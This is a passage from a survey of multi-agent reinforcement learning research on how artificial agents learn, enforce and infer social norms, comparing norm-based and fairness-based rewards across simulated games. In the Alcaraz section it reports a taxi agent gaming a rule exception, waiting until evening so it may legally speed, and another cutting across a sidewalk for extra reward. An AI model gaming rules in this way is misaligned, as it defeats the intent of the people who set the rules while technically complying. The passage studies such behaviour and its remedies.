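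In the model, silly rules help a group only if punishers lose little by showing at every meeting that they are willing to punish. With 60 percent punishers, a member can expect to gain 0.1 from each important meeting, since she is the victim only half the time. If there are ten meetings for every important one, a loss of 0.02 per meeting adds up to 0.2, and a punisher does better by leaving. In simulations with this loss, groups with few silly rules survived, but groups with many collapsed quickly, even though their members began with an accurate and fairly confident belief that most others were punishers.

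Silly rules therefore do little for a group whose members already trust its enforcement, just as the harmless taboo stopped helping agents that had learned to punish. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask whether artificial agents that ignore silly rules could make it harder for people to tell if the important ones still hold. They leave the question open but argue that a machine should know which rules are silly so that it can break those first when it can't follow them all.

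### Prohibitions with exceptions

Real rules usually have exceptions, which a list of forbidden berries does not capture. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), a doctoral thesis from the University of Luxembourg, presents a system for rules with exceptions. The system has a single learning agent, so the sanctions come from a program rather than from co-players.

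The designer writes each norm as a formal statement, such as a ban on stopping when the agent is on the road. Models of interested parties then supply arguments about when the ban should hold. For example, a taxi stops on a city street to pick up a passenger. The taxi company's model outputs the argument that taxis are an exception. The police's model outputs the counterargument that there is a parking spot nearby. This defeats the exception, so the ban applies and the taxi has broken it.

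Designers can write these arguments by hand or use an algorithm that Alcaraz developed to extract exceptions from records of past decisions, but they still have to know the norm beforehand. The algorithm averaged 91.5 percent accuracy on six standard datasets. These datasets cover subjects such as medical diagnoses, congressional votes and types of wine, so the result is only indirect evidence that the algorithm can find exceptions to norms. It scored 98.4 percent on a small dataset of people's choices about whom a self-driving car should spare.

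After each step, the program checks which norms apply and sends the agent a signal of −1 for each violation. The agent keeps this signal separate from its ordinary reward. It learns to predict both, narrows its options to the actions with the fewest expected violations, and picks the most rewarding of those. In one of Alcaraz's examples, stopping illegally for a passenger is worth 100 and driving on to a parking spot is worth 60. The agent would drive on however large the reward for stopping. If the designer had subtracted a penalty φ from the reward for violating the norm, the agent would have stopped unless φ was above 40.

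Alcaraz tested the system on a taxi in a 10-by-10 grid where speeding, driving on the sidewalk and stopping on the road were banned. After two million training steps, the taxi broke no rules and earned 77 of the 79 points possible without violations.

In a second version, the taxi reached the best possible score by exploiting an exception. A taxi carrying a passenger in the evening counted as late and was allowed to speed. Waiting without a passenger carried no penalty in this version, so the taxi waited until evening to pick anyone up and then sped. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. Like the Ik's nighttime roof repairs, it broke no rule, so it could not show up in the program's count of violations.

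Alcaraz's remedy is to have the agent also track whether it caused an exception itself when it could have done otherwise. For example, a tram that may speed only when it is late should not linger at a stop to become late. He tested several versions on six small cases he had designed to cover different kinds of avoidance. An agent that only maximized reward behaved as intended in one case, and the most elaborate version did so in all six. That version also requires the designer to specify which outcomes count as the agent's goals, since lingering may be acceptable if it serves another legitimate purpose.

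### When the rules no longer fit

A written rule is easy to inspect. After an accident, an investigator could reconnect the models of the taxi company and the police to find out which bans applied at that moment and which arguments decided this. This would be much harder if the agent had learned what its group approves of and stored it in a neural network's weights. Even with written rules, the investigator would still have to work out why the taxi's learned policy chose that action.

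A rule written by the designer covers only the situations the designer thought of. Alcaraz mentions that a car may have to drive onto the sidewalk to let a fire truck pass, yet in his taxi world the ban on the sidewalk has no exceptions. A designer can make the agent more flexible by allowing it a small number of expected violations. In one test, a taxi with this allowance cut across a sidewalk tile to get a higher reward, not because anyone needed it to.

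Changing the rules after training is also difficult. An operator can switch a ban on or off if the agent trained with such switches, and Alcaraz's taxi obeyed when the speeding ban applied unexpectedly. But the taxi could not follow a ban added after training, because it would never have learned what that ban required.

In the berry world, the designer could move a taboo to a new berry. Trained agents would probably enforce it at once, because they respond to the marker, but they would have to learn from punishment which berry to avoid. If the pink berry stopped being poisonous, the marker would still appear and agents would keep punishing one another for eating it. Köster and colleagues tested neither change. They note that a taboo on a poisonous berry and a taboo on a harmless one look the same to an agent that has not learned how the poison works, so such an agent could not tell that a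 useful rule had become a silly one.

*The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* (2023) warns that robots that cannot quickly discard outdated norms may help perpetuate them. Its example is a robot that learns from children's stories written 10 or 20 years ago, some of which reflect parenting ideas that have since gone out of fashion. Learning a norm from people does not solve this problem if the agent learns it only once.

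## Simulations in which agents infer norms from behavior and sanctions

When a designer doesn't know a group's rules, an agent joining that group has to work them out for itself. It can learn from what members punish and from how they behave. Vinitsky and colleagues built agents that learn from punishment, while Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built agents that learn from behavior alone in a simulation without punishment.

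### Learning what the group punishes

Vinitsky and colleagues call their agent the Classifier Norm Model (CNM). Agents can zap one another with a short-range beam. Whenever one agent has another in range, the simulation records what the first agent could see just beforehand and whether it fired, with firing counted as disapproval and not firing as approval. Every agent receives the full record but cannot see the others' rewards or policies.

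Each agent then does three things at once:

1. It trains a classifier, a neural network that takes a single image of the scene and estimates how likely the group is to disapprove of the agent in view.
2. When it zaps another agent, it checks the zap against its own classifier. It gains α if the classifier's output is at least 0.5 and loses β if the output is lower.
3. It trains its policy on the sum of this intrinsic reward and its extrinsic reward. The policy also receives the classifier's verdict as an input.

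If Ψ is the classifier's output, the intrinsic reward is

$$\Omega = \begin{cases} +\alpha & \text{if the agent zaps and } \Psi \geq 0.5 \\ -\beta & \text{if the agent zaps and } \Psi < 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{if the agent does not zap} \end{cases}$$

The formula contains no reward for compliance, so only other agents' zaps discourage violations. The first zap freezes its target for 25 steps. A second zap within 50 steps removes the target for another 25 steps and subtracts 10 from its reward.

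Agents therefore learn from the public record whom to punish, but not directly how to behave. An agent may have a record of a hundred others being punished for free-riding and still have to learn not to do it by being punished itself. In the theory of appropriateness by Leibo and colleagues, by contrast, seeing or hearing about a sanction also makes onlookers more likely to comply.

An agent also has no reason to comply when nobody can catch it. Both games below reduce this problem by making recent conduct visible. An agent takes on the color of whatever it last planted or cleaned, and it can turn gray if it eats without working.

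### How a weak pattern becomes a norm

Agents refrain from zapping far more often than they zap, so the researchers give the two kinds of event equal total weight when they train the classifier. An output above 0.5 therefore means that agents zap in this situation more often than average, though they may still refrain nearly every time.

Suppose agents meet gray and red co-players equally often, and they zap 3 percent of the gray ones and 1 percent of the red ones. An ideal classifier trained on the weighted data would output about 0.60 for gray and 0.33 for red. Zapping a gray agent then adds α to the reward and zapping a red one subtracts β, so agents learn to zap gray agents more and red agents less. The next batch of data shows a larger gap between the colors, and gray agents have more reason to start planting red. With unweighted data, the outputs would have been 0.03 and 0.01, and every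 zap would have led to a penalty.

Vinitsky and colleagues call this magnification of early, accidental patterns a bandwagon effect. The classifier's training probably explains part of how a group arrives at a particular norm, though they do not claim to explain it completely.

### Results in two games

The researchers compared CNM agents with selfish agents that used the same learning algorithm. One game was a version of Allelopathic Harvest, the berry-planting game, with 16 agents and three berry colors. Half the agents preferred red, half preferred green, and none preferred blue. They ran this game with 20 random seeds.

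They ran the other game, Clean Up with Startup Problem, with 10 seeds. Its river contains two kinds of pollution, and apples grow faster when one kind greatly outweighs the other. If agents clean both kinds equally, no apples grow, so they have to share the cleaning and agree on which kind to clean.

CNM groups earned more than selfish groups in both games, even after subtracting losses from punishment and excluding the intrinsic reward. In Allelopathic Harvest, the most common color covered more than half of the field on average. In Clean Up, the groups concentrated on one kind of pollution.

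The agents achieved this while zapping about as often as selfish agents in Allelopathic Harvest and more often in Clean Up, but they chose different targets. In Allelopathic Harvest, CNM made free-riders and agents planting the second most common color more likely to be zapped than agents planting the most common one.

Results varied widely between runs, partly because some groups settled on blue. If agents happen to plant blue early in training and zap those who plant nothing, the classifier learns to label blue planters as approved, and the group's punishments then keep the field blue.

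A blue field is still better than no convention. Berries ripen three times as fast in a single-color field as in one split evenly among three colors. A blue berry is worth 1 to every agent, and a red one is worth 1.5 on average. If agents eat everything that ripens, a blue field therefore gives them two thirds of the reward of a red one and 1.8 times the reward of an evenly mixed field, even if the agents in the mixed field share out the berries as well as possible. These figures leave out the time spent planting and punishing.

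### Private sanctions and smaller rewards

The researchers then changed parts of the design in Clean Up, again with ten seeds for each change. In one test, each classifier learned only from the sanctions its own agent had observed. These groups still did better than selfish ones but not as well as groups with a public record, probably because each classifier had fewer training examples.

Sarkar, Blair and colleagues (2024) point out in *Normative Modules* that real sanctions are often not public, so an agent may see too few to train a classifier. The method still worked without the public record, but in a small world where agents often meet. A larger world, where each agent sees only a tiny share of the sanctions, would be a harder test.

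In another test, the researchers changed the intrinsic reward values from the usual α = 1 and β = 2 for this game to 0.9 each. An apple is worth 1, so an agent could now profit from zapping a blameless rival if this got it one more apple. The group's earnings fell slightly but stayed above those of selfish agents. The test changed both the size of the penalty and its ratio to the reward, so it can't show which caused the decline. It does show that the method works without the exact values the researchers had chosen. In Allelopathic Harvest, they used much smaller values, α = 0.2 and β = 0.4.

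### Inferring rules from what others leave undone

Someone who sees a hungry person walk past a ripe apple may suspect that a rule forbids taking it. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan turn this reasoning into an algorithm. Their agents assume that everyone pursues their own rewards within one shared set of rules, and they look for the rules that best explain what others do.

The simulated world combines elements of Harvest and Cleanup and gives each agent a marked territory. An agent's appearance shows its role as a cleaner, farmer or "egalitarian." The researchers gave the agents a list of 68 candidate rules. Some are prohibitions, such as not taking apples from another agent's territory. Others are obligations with a deadline, such as requiring a cleaner to clean the river within 20 steps when more than 30 percent of it is dirty.

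An agent's reward is

$$U_i = r_i - \sum_{\nu} P_i(\nu)\, C_i(\nu)\, \nu(h)$$

where $P_i(\nu)$ is the agent's belief that rule $\nu$ is in force, $C_i(\nu)$ is its penalty for breaking the rule, and $\nu(h)$ is 1 if its conduct breaks the rule and 0 otherwise. Unlike CNM's reward, this one rewards compliance directly. In practice, the agents use a shortcut. In some experiments they obey every rule they consider at least 95 percent likely. In others they repeatedly draw a random set of rules to obey, and likelier rules come up more often.

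After seeing a co-player take action $a$, the agent updates its belief in each rule separately:

$$\frac{P(\nu \mid a)}{1 - P(\nu \mid a)} = \frac{P(\nu)}{1 - P(\nu)} \times \frac{\pi(a \mid \nu)}{\pi(a \mid \text{no rule})}$$

This is Bayes' rule in odds form. The last fraction compares how likely the action would be with and without the rule. To calculate these likelihoods, the agent estimates how much each possible action is worth to the co-player and assumes the co-player chooses an action worth $Q$ with probability proportional to $e^{Q}$. Better actions are then more likely, but mistakes are possible.

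For example, suppose a co-player stands next to an apple in someone else's territory. It can eat the apple or walk on, and only the immediate payoffs matter. If no rule forbids eating the apple, eating is worth 1 and walking on is worth 0, so the co-player eats with probability $e/(e+1)$, or 73 percent. If a rule does forbid it, the penalty of 1 for breaking the rule cancels the value of the apple, and the co-player eats with probability 50 percent.

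The researchers give every candidate rule a starting probability of 5 percent. If the co-player walks on without eating the apple, the odds that the rule exists are multiplied by 1.86, because this had a 50 percent chance of happening with the rule and a 27 percent chance without it. The odds would be multiplied by 0.68 if the co-player ate the apple.

| What the agent has seen | Belief in the rule |
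|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 5.0% |
| A co-player walks past an apple | 8.9% |
| Ten such cases | 96.3% |
| Ten such cases, then one co-player eats an apple | 94.7% |

The agent would start to obey after ten cases and stop after the first violation. Assuming that the rules are shared speeds this up, because the agent can pool its observations of different co-players without working out what each one believes.

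### What newcomers learned

In the main experiment, a newcomer spent 300 steps with three experienced agents who followed up to five rules. The researchers ran each condition 13 times. With all five rules in force, the newcomer learned 83 percent of them on average, or about four. But it also came to believe in roughly nine rules that nobody was following, so only 32 percent of the rules it believed in were real.

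More observation made this worse. After 75 steps, the newcomer had found a quarter of the rules, and about half of its beliefs were correct. Over the remaining steps, it found most of the other rules but picked up false ones even faster.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan trace many of these errors to two causes. First, agents can avoid a situation for reasons other than a rule against it. Because the cleaners kept the river fairly clean, nobody moved around while it was more than 55 percent dirty, and some newcomers concluded that moving at such times was forbidden. Such a newcomer would stand still just when the river most needed cleaning. Second, many candidate rules overlap. An agent that cleans whenever the river is 30 percent dirty also satisfies a rule to clean at 40 percent, and a learner that updates its belief in each rule separately does not notice that one rule already explains the behavior.

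The newcomer also missed a real rule, which required farmers to pay cleaners in apples. Farmers had to chase the cleaners to pay them and often failed. The newcomer's belief in this obligation averaged only 40 percent, because it couldn't distinguish a rule that is hard to follow from the absence of a rule.

Newcomers built from language models also mistake habits for rules. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, placed a newcomer in a group that answers exam questions together. The others refused to share their reasoning unless the newcomer's messages followed a hidden rule, such as including a particular symbol. Some members also had personal habits that nobody enforced, and the newcomers copied these along with the rule. When the habits included opening with a sonnet under a 200-word limit, the newcomers still copied them, and both their answers and their compliance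 with the rule got worse. Paying attention to which messages the group had refused reduced the copying but did not eliminate it. Sanctions therefore seem to help agents tell rules from habits, and an agent that learns from behavior alone lacks this evidence.

### Passing rules on and starting from nothing

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also tested whether rules survive when a group's members change. Six agents lived for a fixed number of steps, and a newcomer in the same role replaced each one that died. A prohibition on overpicking survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but agents with lifespans of 600 steps did not reliably pass on obligations. Most obligations applied to a single role, so a newcomer often had only one agent to learn from. The agents also chose again which rules to obey every ten steps, and could abandon an obligation halfway through.

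In the last experiment, three agents began with no established rules, all with a 5 percent belief in each candidate rule. Each tried randomly drawn rules for 15 steps at a time. When one agent happened to avoid an action, the others' belief in a rule against it rose, and they became more likely to try that rule themselves. Their beliefs diverged at first, but by the end of the 300 steps all three agreed on several rules.

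This is another bandwagon effect, but without punishment, and it also produced arbitrary results, as in the blue berry fields. A duty for egalitarians to clean the river emerged in about 8 of the 13 runs, and a ban on moving while facing east emerged in about 6. The agents had a built-in penalty for breaking any rule they believed in, so they had no reason to drop a pointless one.

Groups that followed the researchers' five rules earned more and kept more of their orchards alive than groups that followed none, mainly because of the cleaning duties. This is better evidence for those five rules than for the method of inferring them. The result also depends on agents being inclined to comply, because a selfish agent could take apples from anyone's territory and no other agent would stop it.

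### Data, rules and missing violations

The Bayesian method needs far less data than CNM. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's newcomer needed 300 steps, whereas CNM groups in Allelopathic Harvest did most of their learning in the first 100 million. The comparison is unfair to CNM, because the newcomer began with a good model of how the world works, a full view of it, and a list of candidate rules that included the correct ones. A CNM agent begins with none of these and has to learn to move, eat and plant from images. The Bayesian agent also does far more computation per step, because it has to work out what its co-players would do under each candidate rule.

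The CNM and Bayesian agents can also represent different rules. The CNM classifier takes a single image as input, so it can learn only rules whose violations are visible in that image. Changing the agents' colors made free-riding visible. Without such a mark, the classifier could not learn a rule that farmers must pay cleaners every 30 steps, because no single image shows when the last payment was made. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that short video clips might help. The Bayesian agent can handle rules with deadlines, roles and exceptions, but only if those rules are on the designer's list. CNM doesn't need a list, so it could learn to punish behavior its designers never thought of.

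In CNM, if every agent follows a rule, nobody is punished for breaking it, so a newcomer's classifier has no examples to learn from. Agents still occasionally zap one another by accident or to get at food, and because classifiers compare each situation with the average, those of established members may start to label whoever receives these zaps as a wrongdoer. Vinitsky and colleagues prevent this mislabeling by freezing the classifier partway through training, but it then can't learn new norms.

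The Bayesian agent can learn from compliance itself if it sees others give something up. Each apple that others leave alone in a neighbor's territory is evidence of a rule against taking it, even if nobody ever steals one. The agent learns less when the occasion for following a rule never arises, and it may then infer a rule that does not exist to explain the absence, as the newcomers did with the dirty river.

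Members can also show that they would punish a violation before anyone commits one, as they do in the model of silly rules by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. Researchers can also supply the evidence, as Li and colleagues do in NormGym by including at least one rule-breaker in every learning episode, though a real group may not provide such evidence.

### Specified or inferred norms

When a designer knows the rule, stating it is usually more reliable than having an agent infer it. In NormGym, the same language model completed its task without a violation in 90.7 percent of trials when it was told the rule and in 44 percent when it had to infer it. A written rule is also easier to inspect than a norm stored in network weights, as in CNM. Norms learned with Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's method are also easier to inspect, because an agent's beliefs are a list of readable rules, each with a probability.

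A group's stated rule may not be the one it enforces. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) gives the example of a road with a written speed limit of 65 miles per hour where drivers customarily go 75. An agent that followed the written rule would drive at 65 and annoy the drivers behind it, while one that inferred the rule from other drivers would probably break the law. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that even a numerical limit depends on circumstances such as visibility and whether children are nearby. They conclude that designers can't simply impose formal rules and that agents will often have to learn how the rules work in practice.

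Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, make a similar comparison for multi-agent systems. Norms that emerge from interaction suit changing environments where nobody can list the rules in advance, but they may be inefficient, unstable or unjust, and early accidents can become entrenched. The blue fields and the ban on moving while facing east are small examples of such accidents.

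An agent that infers norms can also change them. CNM agents learn what the group punishes and then punish accordingly, which alters the data they learn from next. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a similar feedback loop between people and personal AI assistants. Each assistant learns its user's values from past behavior and also pulls the user toward those values. If the pull is strong and does not adapt, people can get stuck with old values while their circumstances change.

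A designer can combine the two approaches. In simulations by Sarkar and colleagues, institutions announce rules and the agent infers which institution the group actually obeys. Their language-model agents identified the right institution faster than agents without this ability, and were better at ignoring one that nobody followed. This makes the agent's problem much smaller, but it works only in groups that have an institution they obey.

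In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's model, a designer can choose how strongly an agent believes in each rule at the start. In the apple example, an agent that starts out 99 percent confident in a rule would fall below the 95 percent threshold after seeing five violations and no compliance, while one that starts at 100 percent would stay certain whatever it saw. A designer could therefore fix a few rules permanently, start others high enough that only repeated violations would overturn them, and leave local customs at 5 percent for the agent to discover.

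## Direct comparisons of fairness rewards and norm rewards

CNM groups and many inequity-averse groups earn more than selfish groups. Vinitsky and colleagues never tested CNM against inequity-averse or SVO agents, so a designer can't determine from these results which reward is better. Their tasks also differed from the original Cleanup and Harvest by requiring agents to agree on a berry color or a kind of pollution.

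| Study | Tasks | Compared with | What agents must know about others | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues (inequity aversion) | Cleanup, Harvest | Selfish agents | Their rewards | Group reward |
| McKee and colleagues (SVO) | Cleanup, HarvestPatch | Selfish agents and other target angles | Their rewards | Group reward, equality, median earnings |
| Vinitsky and colleagues (CNM) | Allelopathic Harvest, Clean Up with Startup Problem | Selfish agents | When they could have sanctioned, what they saw, and whether they did | Group reward, share of the leading color or pollution type |
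| Mohamed and colleagues (inferred rewards) | Clean Up, Commons Harvest, Escape Room | Selfish agents and agents that read true rewards | Their observations and actions | Group reward, poorest agent's reward, Nash welfare |

Even on a single task, the ranking can depend on the measure. Nash welfare is a geometric average of the agents' earnings, so it falls toward zero if any agent gets nothing. In Mohamed and colleagues' Clean Up experiments, the altruists with the largest harvest had a Nash welfare of only 70, while inequity-averse agents that inferred one another's rewards reached 270 with a harvest about 12 percent smaller.

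Some recent papers discuss both kinds of reward but test only one. *Beyond Mandatory Federations* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes CNM and inequity aversion, but of the two, it lists only inequity aversion among its baselines. *Fairness over Equality* also mentions CNM but builds only on inequity aversion and SVO.

### Private rewards and public sanctions

Vinitsky and colleagues argue for learning from sanctions partly because rewards are often private, while sanctions can be public. A company may be unable to share its agent's reward if it built that reward from users' personal data. It may also want to change the reward later without affecting everyone else's agents. People can also sanction machines the same way machines sanction one another, for example by leaving a one-star review. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that a database of sanctions could help self-driving cars adapt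 to the driving customs of different cities.

But CNM's classifier also learns from the times when agents could have fired and didn't, so it needs more than a list of sanctions. The paper's example for traffic is a dashcam and microphone that stream every opportunity to honk, including those that drivers let pass. This would keep the cars' rewards private but reveal a great deal about where they go. CNM agents can instead learn from just the sanctions they observe themselves, but then they perform less well.

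CNM agents share a record of sanctions, but they have no centralized critic (a shared network that evaluates the agents' behavior). *Fairness over Equality* therefore overstates CNM's need for central control when it groups CNM with methods that often need such a critic.

Fairness rewards don't always require access to others' rewards either. In Mohamed and colleagues' method, each agent learns to predict its own reward and uses the same predictor to estimate the others' rewards. But during training it receives every other agent's observations and actions, so this method also has agents share other data instead of their rewards.

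The prediction is also wrong if agents value things differently. In a test of this in Clean Up, an apple was worth 2 to two of the five agents and 1 to the rest. Agents that inferred rewards still divided their earnings more evenly than agents that read the true rewards, and their groups earned about as much. With either method, though, the two agents that valued apples more earned about twice as much as the others.

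Privacy alone is therefore not enough reason to choose norm rewards over fairness rewards, or the reverse. A stronger argument for sanctions is that they can guide agents with different tastes. In Allelopathic Harvest, a CNM agent can learn whom its co-players punish without knowing which berries they prefer.

### Five rewards in the same games

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) come closer to a direct test in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They gave agents rewards based on different moral theories and paired each type of agent with every other type in three repeated games. The table shows one player's payoff in a single round.

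| Game | Both cooperate | Cooperating with a defector | Defecting on a cooperator | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Stag Hunt | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

The Volunteer's Dilemma contains only greed. A player gains by defecting on a cooperator, but does better to cooperate if the other player defects.

Each pair of agents played 10,000 rounds, and the researchers repeated this 100 times. The agents used Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each move in each situation. Here, the situation was the pair of moves from the previous round. The agents chose at random at first, then relied more and more on their estimates.

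| Agent | Reward in each round |
|---|---|
| Selfish | $r_i$ |
| Utilitarian | $r_i + r_j$ |
| Equality | $1 - \dfrac{\lvert r_i - r_j\rvert}{r_i + r_j}$ |
| Deontological | −5 for defecting if the other player cooperated in the previous round, otherwise 0 |
| Kindness | 5 for cooperating, otherwise 0 |

Here $r_i$ is the agent's own payoff and $r_j$ is the other player's. The utilitarian and equality rewards depend on outcomes, and the deontological and kindness rewards depend on norms. A sixth agent combined the equality and kindness rewards. Unlike most of the agents in earlier simulations, the moral agents learned from the moral reward alone, without adding it to their own payoff.

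The next table gives the results for the Prisoner's Dilemma. "Cooperative" stands for the utilitarian, deontological and kindness agents, which behaved alike. The paper presents total payoff and equality as color-coded charts covering all 10,000 rounds, so the last two columns are calculated from the moves in the final round, using the formula above for equality.

| Pair | Final round | Total payoff | Equality |
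|---|---|---|---|
| Two cooperative agents | Both cooperate in every run | 6 | 1 |
| Cooperative and equality | Equality agent exploits the other in 15–20% of runs | 5.80–5.85 | 0.88–0.91 |
| Two equality agents | Both defect in 50% of runs | At most 5 | At most 1 |
| Cooperative and selfish | Selfish agent exploits the other in every run | 5 | 0.4 |
| Equality and selfish | Both defect in every run | 4 | 1 |

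Tennant and colleagues conclude that the equality reward produced less equality than the other moral rewards. This is true when the co-player is cooperative. With a selfish co-player, the equality agent achieved perfect equality, with both players receiving 2, while the cooperative agents received 1 and their selfish co-player received 4.

### Why the rewards led to different behavior

The equality agent gets a reward of 1 when the players make the same move and 0.4 when one exploits the other, so it is effectively playing a coordination game in which mutual defection is as good as mutual cooperation. The same is true in the other two games, the Volunteer's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, where two equality agents both defected in 40 percent and 48 percent of runs, respectively. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, mutual defection gives both players the lowest possible payoff. Selfish agents both defected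 in that game in no more than a quarter of runs.

The equality agent's exploitation of cooperative partners was a sign that it hadn't finished learning, since it would have received more reward by cooperating. When Tennant and colleagues extended training to 50,000 rounds, it learned to cooperate fully. But two equality agents that are already defecting on each other receive the highest possible reward, so they have no incentive to change.

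The utilitarian and kindness agents get more reward for cooperating than for defecting, whatever the other player does. Cooperating always raises the sum of the payoffs in these three games, and the kindness agent gets a reward of 5 for cooperating regardless of the payoffs. Both therefore cooperated fully with other cooperative agents, and a selfish agent exploited both in every run of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The utilitarian reward depends on outcomes and the kindness reward on a norm, so the results don't show an advantage for either family. They fit the earlier theoretical result that the important distinction is whether a reward depends on what the other player does.

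The deontological agent's norm is conditional, so it loses nothing by defecting on a defector. Yet it cooperated with the selfish agent in every run, while it defected in about half of the runs against a program that always defected. Its reward against a defector is 0 for either move, so the difference may come from how the software chooses between equally rewarded moves.

Norm-based rewards had an advantage in learning. In one test, Tennant and colleagues paired each agent with another of the same type in the Prisoner's Dilemma and had agents choose at random only 5 percent of the time from the start. The deontological and kindness agents still learned to cooperate. The utilitarian and equality agents got stuck in whatever outcome arose early, and each of the four possible outcomes occurred in about a quarter of runs. This is likely because these two rewards also depend on the other player's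 move, so an agent needs more experience to estimate the value of its own move.

Combining the two rewards did not produce an agent with the strengths of both. An agent that gave equality and kindness equal weight behaved like the kindness agent, and selfish agents exploited it just as much. Mixed agents began to defend themselves only when equality had more than 80 percent of the weight, and they then behaved like pure equality agents.

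### Limits of the comparison

The norm-based agents did not have to learn a norm, because the designers chose cooperation as the approved behavior and rewarded it directly. The kindness agent's perfect record therefore mostly confirms that Q-learning can learn a behavior it is rewarded for. There was also no wider group to approve or disapprove of what the agents did.

Removing the agents' own payoffs also made cooperation easier. Suppose each agent instead learned from the sum of its payoff and its moral reward, and played one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with a cooperator. The kindness agent would still cooperate, because it would get 8 for cooperating and 4 for defecting. But the equality agent would defect, because it would get 4 for cooperating and 4.4 for defecting. Its moral reward would need about 1.7 times the weight to make cooperation worthwhile. Against an agent that always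 defects, the deontological agent would get 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, with no penalty, so a selfish agent could no longer exploit it so easily.

### Mixed populations, language models and learned norms

Agents in the 2023 experiments could not leave a partner who exploited them. In *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (2024), the same researchers put agents with different moral rewards into one population and let them choose partners for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They found that some kinds of moral agent could steer selfish agents toward cooperation.

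*Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2024) fine-tunes a language model on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with deontological and utilitarian rewards. The training could make a model unlearn a selfish strategy, and some of the moral strategies carried over to other matrix games. Neither reward penalizes inequality, so the experiment doesn't compare a norm reward with a fairness reward in that sense.

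*Pedagogical Games* (2026) also fine-tunes language models on explicit moral rewards, using numerical games with no moral language. Harmful actions in unrelated interactive environments fell by up to 35 percent, but only after training on repeated public goods games, so the choice of game can matter as well as the choice of reward.

*Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (2024) combines fairness and norm learning in a world where agents can throw berries to one another. All the agents learn norms, but some also follow John Rawls's principle of giving priority to whoever is worst off. The researchers counted a norm as established once more than 90 percent of agents had adopted it. They also normalized the rewards so that agents with the fairness principle did not receive more of them. Groups of these agents used cooperative norms more often, and their norms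 applied to a wider range of situations. These results suggest that fairness can improve the norms a group learns. They can't show whether fairness or norm learning works better alone, because the study had no group with fairness but without norm learning.

### A fair test

A direct test could use two versions of Cleanup, the original and the one with a start-up problem. Both versions would have the same map, group size and sanctions, and agents would change color after cleaning or eating. Researchers would train five groups of agents with the same algorithm for the same number of steps: selfish, inequity-averse, SVO, CNM, and CNM combined with inequity aversion.

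If inequity-averse agents did as well as CNM agents in the first version but worse in the second, the norm reward's advantage would be in coordination. If CNM agents did better in both, the norm reward would also be better at preventing free-riding. SVO or inequity-averse agents might still do better than CNM agents in the first version, because they would have a reason to clean without first learning whom to punish.

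The test would need two controls. One would give agents the same intrinsic rewards and penalties for zapping as CNM does, but shuffle the classifier's outputs. If this worked as well as CNM, the benefit would come from zapping itself and not from a shared norm. The other would only rescale each agent's own reward. Mohamed and colleagues included a control like this, which used no information about other agents but had the highest Nash welfare in Commons Harvest.

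Experiments should vary the information agents have separately from the reward they are trained on. Inequity-averse agents could see everyone's rewards in one condition and infer them from what they observe in another. CNM agents could use the public record of sanctions in one condition and only the sanctions they observe in another. Otherwise, a reward might appear better just because its agents knew more.

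Each reward would also need the same amount of tuning. Mohamed and colleagues chose their settings using a few random seeds and then trained new agents on eight others, which prevents a lucky run during tuning from deciding the result. The final comparison should use more than eight seeds. With ten runs per reward, researchers would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 1.3 standard deviations, and they would often miss smaller ones. About 25 runs per reward would give them the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.8 standard deviations.

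The researchers should also decide in advance how to weigh the group's total earnings, after fines, against the earnings of its poorest agent. A group that relies on two unpaid cleaners could rank higher than another group on total earnings but lower on the earnings of its poorest agent.

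## Tests with unfamiliar co-players

Almost all the scores so far come from agents playing with the co-players they trained with. These scores may not predict how the agents would do with strangers, because agents can overfit to one another, learning habits that work only with their training partners. For example, if one agent in a Cleanup group always goes to the river, the others can earn the most without ever learning to clean. If those others then join strangers who also wait for someone else to clean, no apples grow, despite their high scores in the original group.

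A conditional reward doesn't guarantee that an agent will respond well to unfamiliar co-players. In theory, an inequity-averse agent should cooperate with a cooperator and defect on a defector. But a trained agent follows its learned policy, and one that trained only among cooperators never had to learn how to treat a defector. The intrinsic reward has no further effect after training unless the designer lets the agent keep learning.

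### The Melting Pot protocol

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a standard test of how agents behave with unfamiliar co-players. The test combines a "substrate" (a simulated world with its map and rules) with a "background population" of co-players that the researchers trained separately. Agents can train in the substrate without limit, but they don't meet the background population until the test. During the test, they can respond to what they see, but their networks stay fixed.

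In visitor mode, strangers outnumber the agents under test, which often shows whether those agents can fit in with local conventions. In resident mode, the agents under test are the majority, and the mode tests whether they keep cooperating when a few newcomers join. A further mode fills every place with copies of one agent. This exposes specialists, since a group of only apple eaters has nobody to clean.

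The main score is the average reward of the agents under test, not counting the unfamiliar co-players' rewards. A score of 0 usually corresponds to an agent that acts at random, and 1 to a selfish agent that trained on the test itself. The unfamiliar co-players are designed to have particular habits. In Clean Up, for example, one kind cleans only while others are cleaning.

Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022), in *Melting Pot 2.0*, expanded the suite from about 85 tests to more than 250, in over 50 substrates.

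### Prosocial agents among strangers

Both papers compared selfish agents with "prosocial" versions that trained on the group's average reward. In a two-player game, a prosocial agent gives the other player's reward the same weight as its own. Neither paper tested inequity aversion or a norm-compliance reward.

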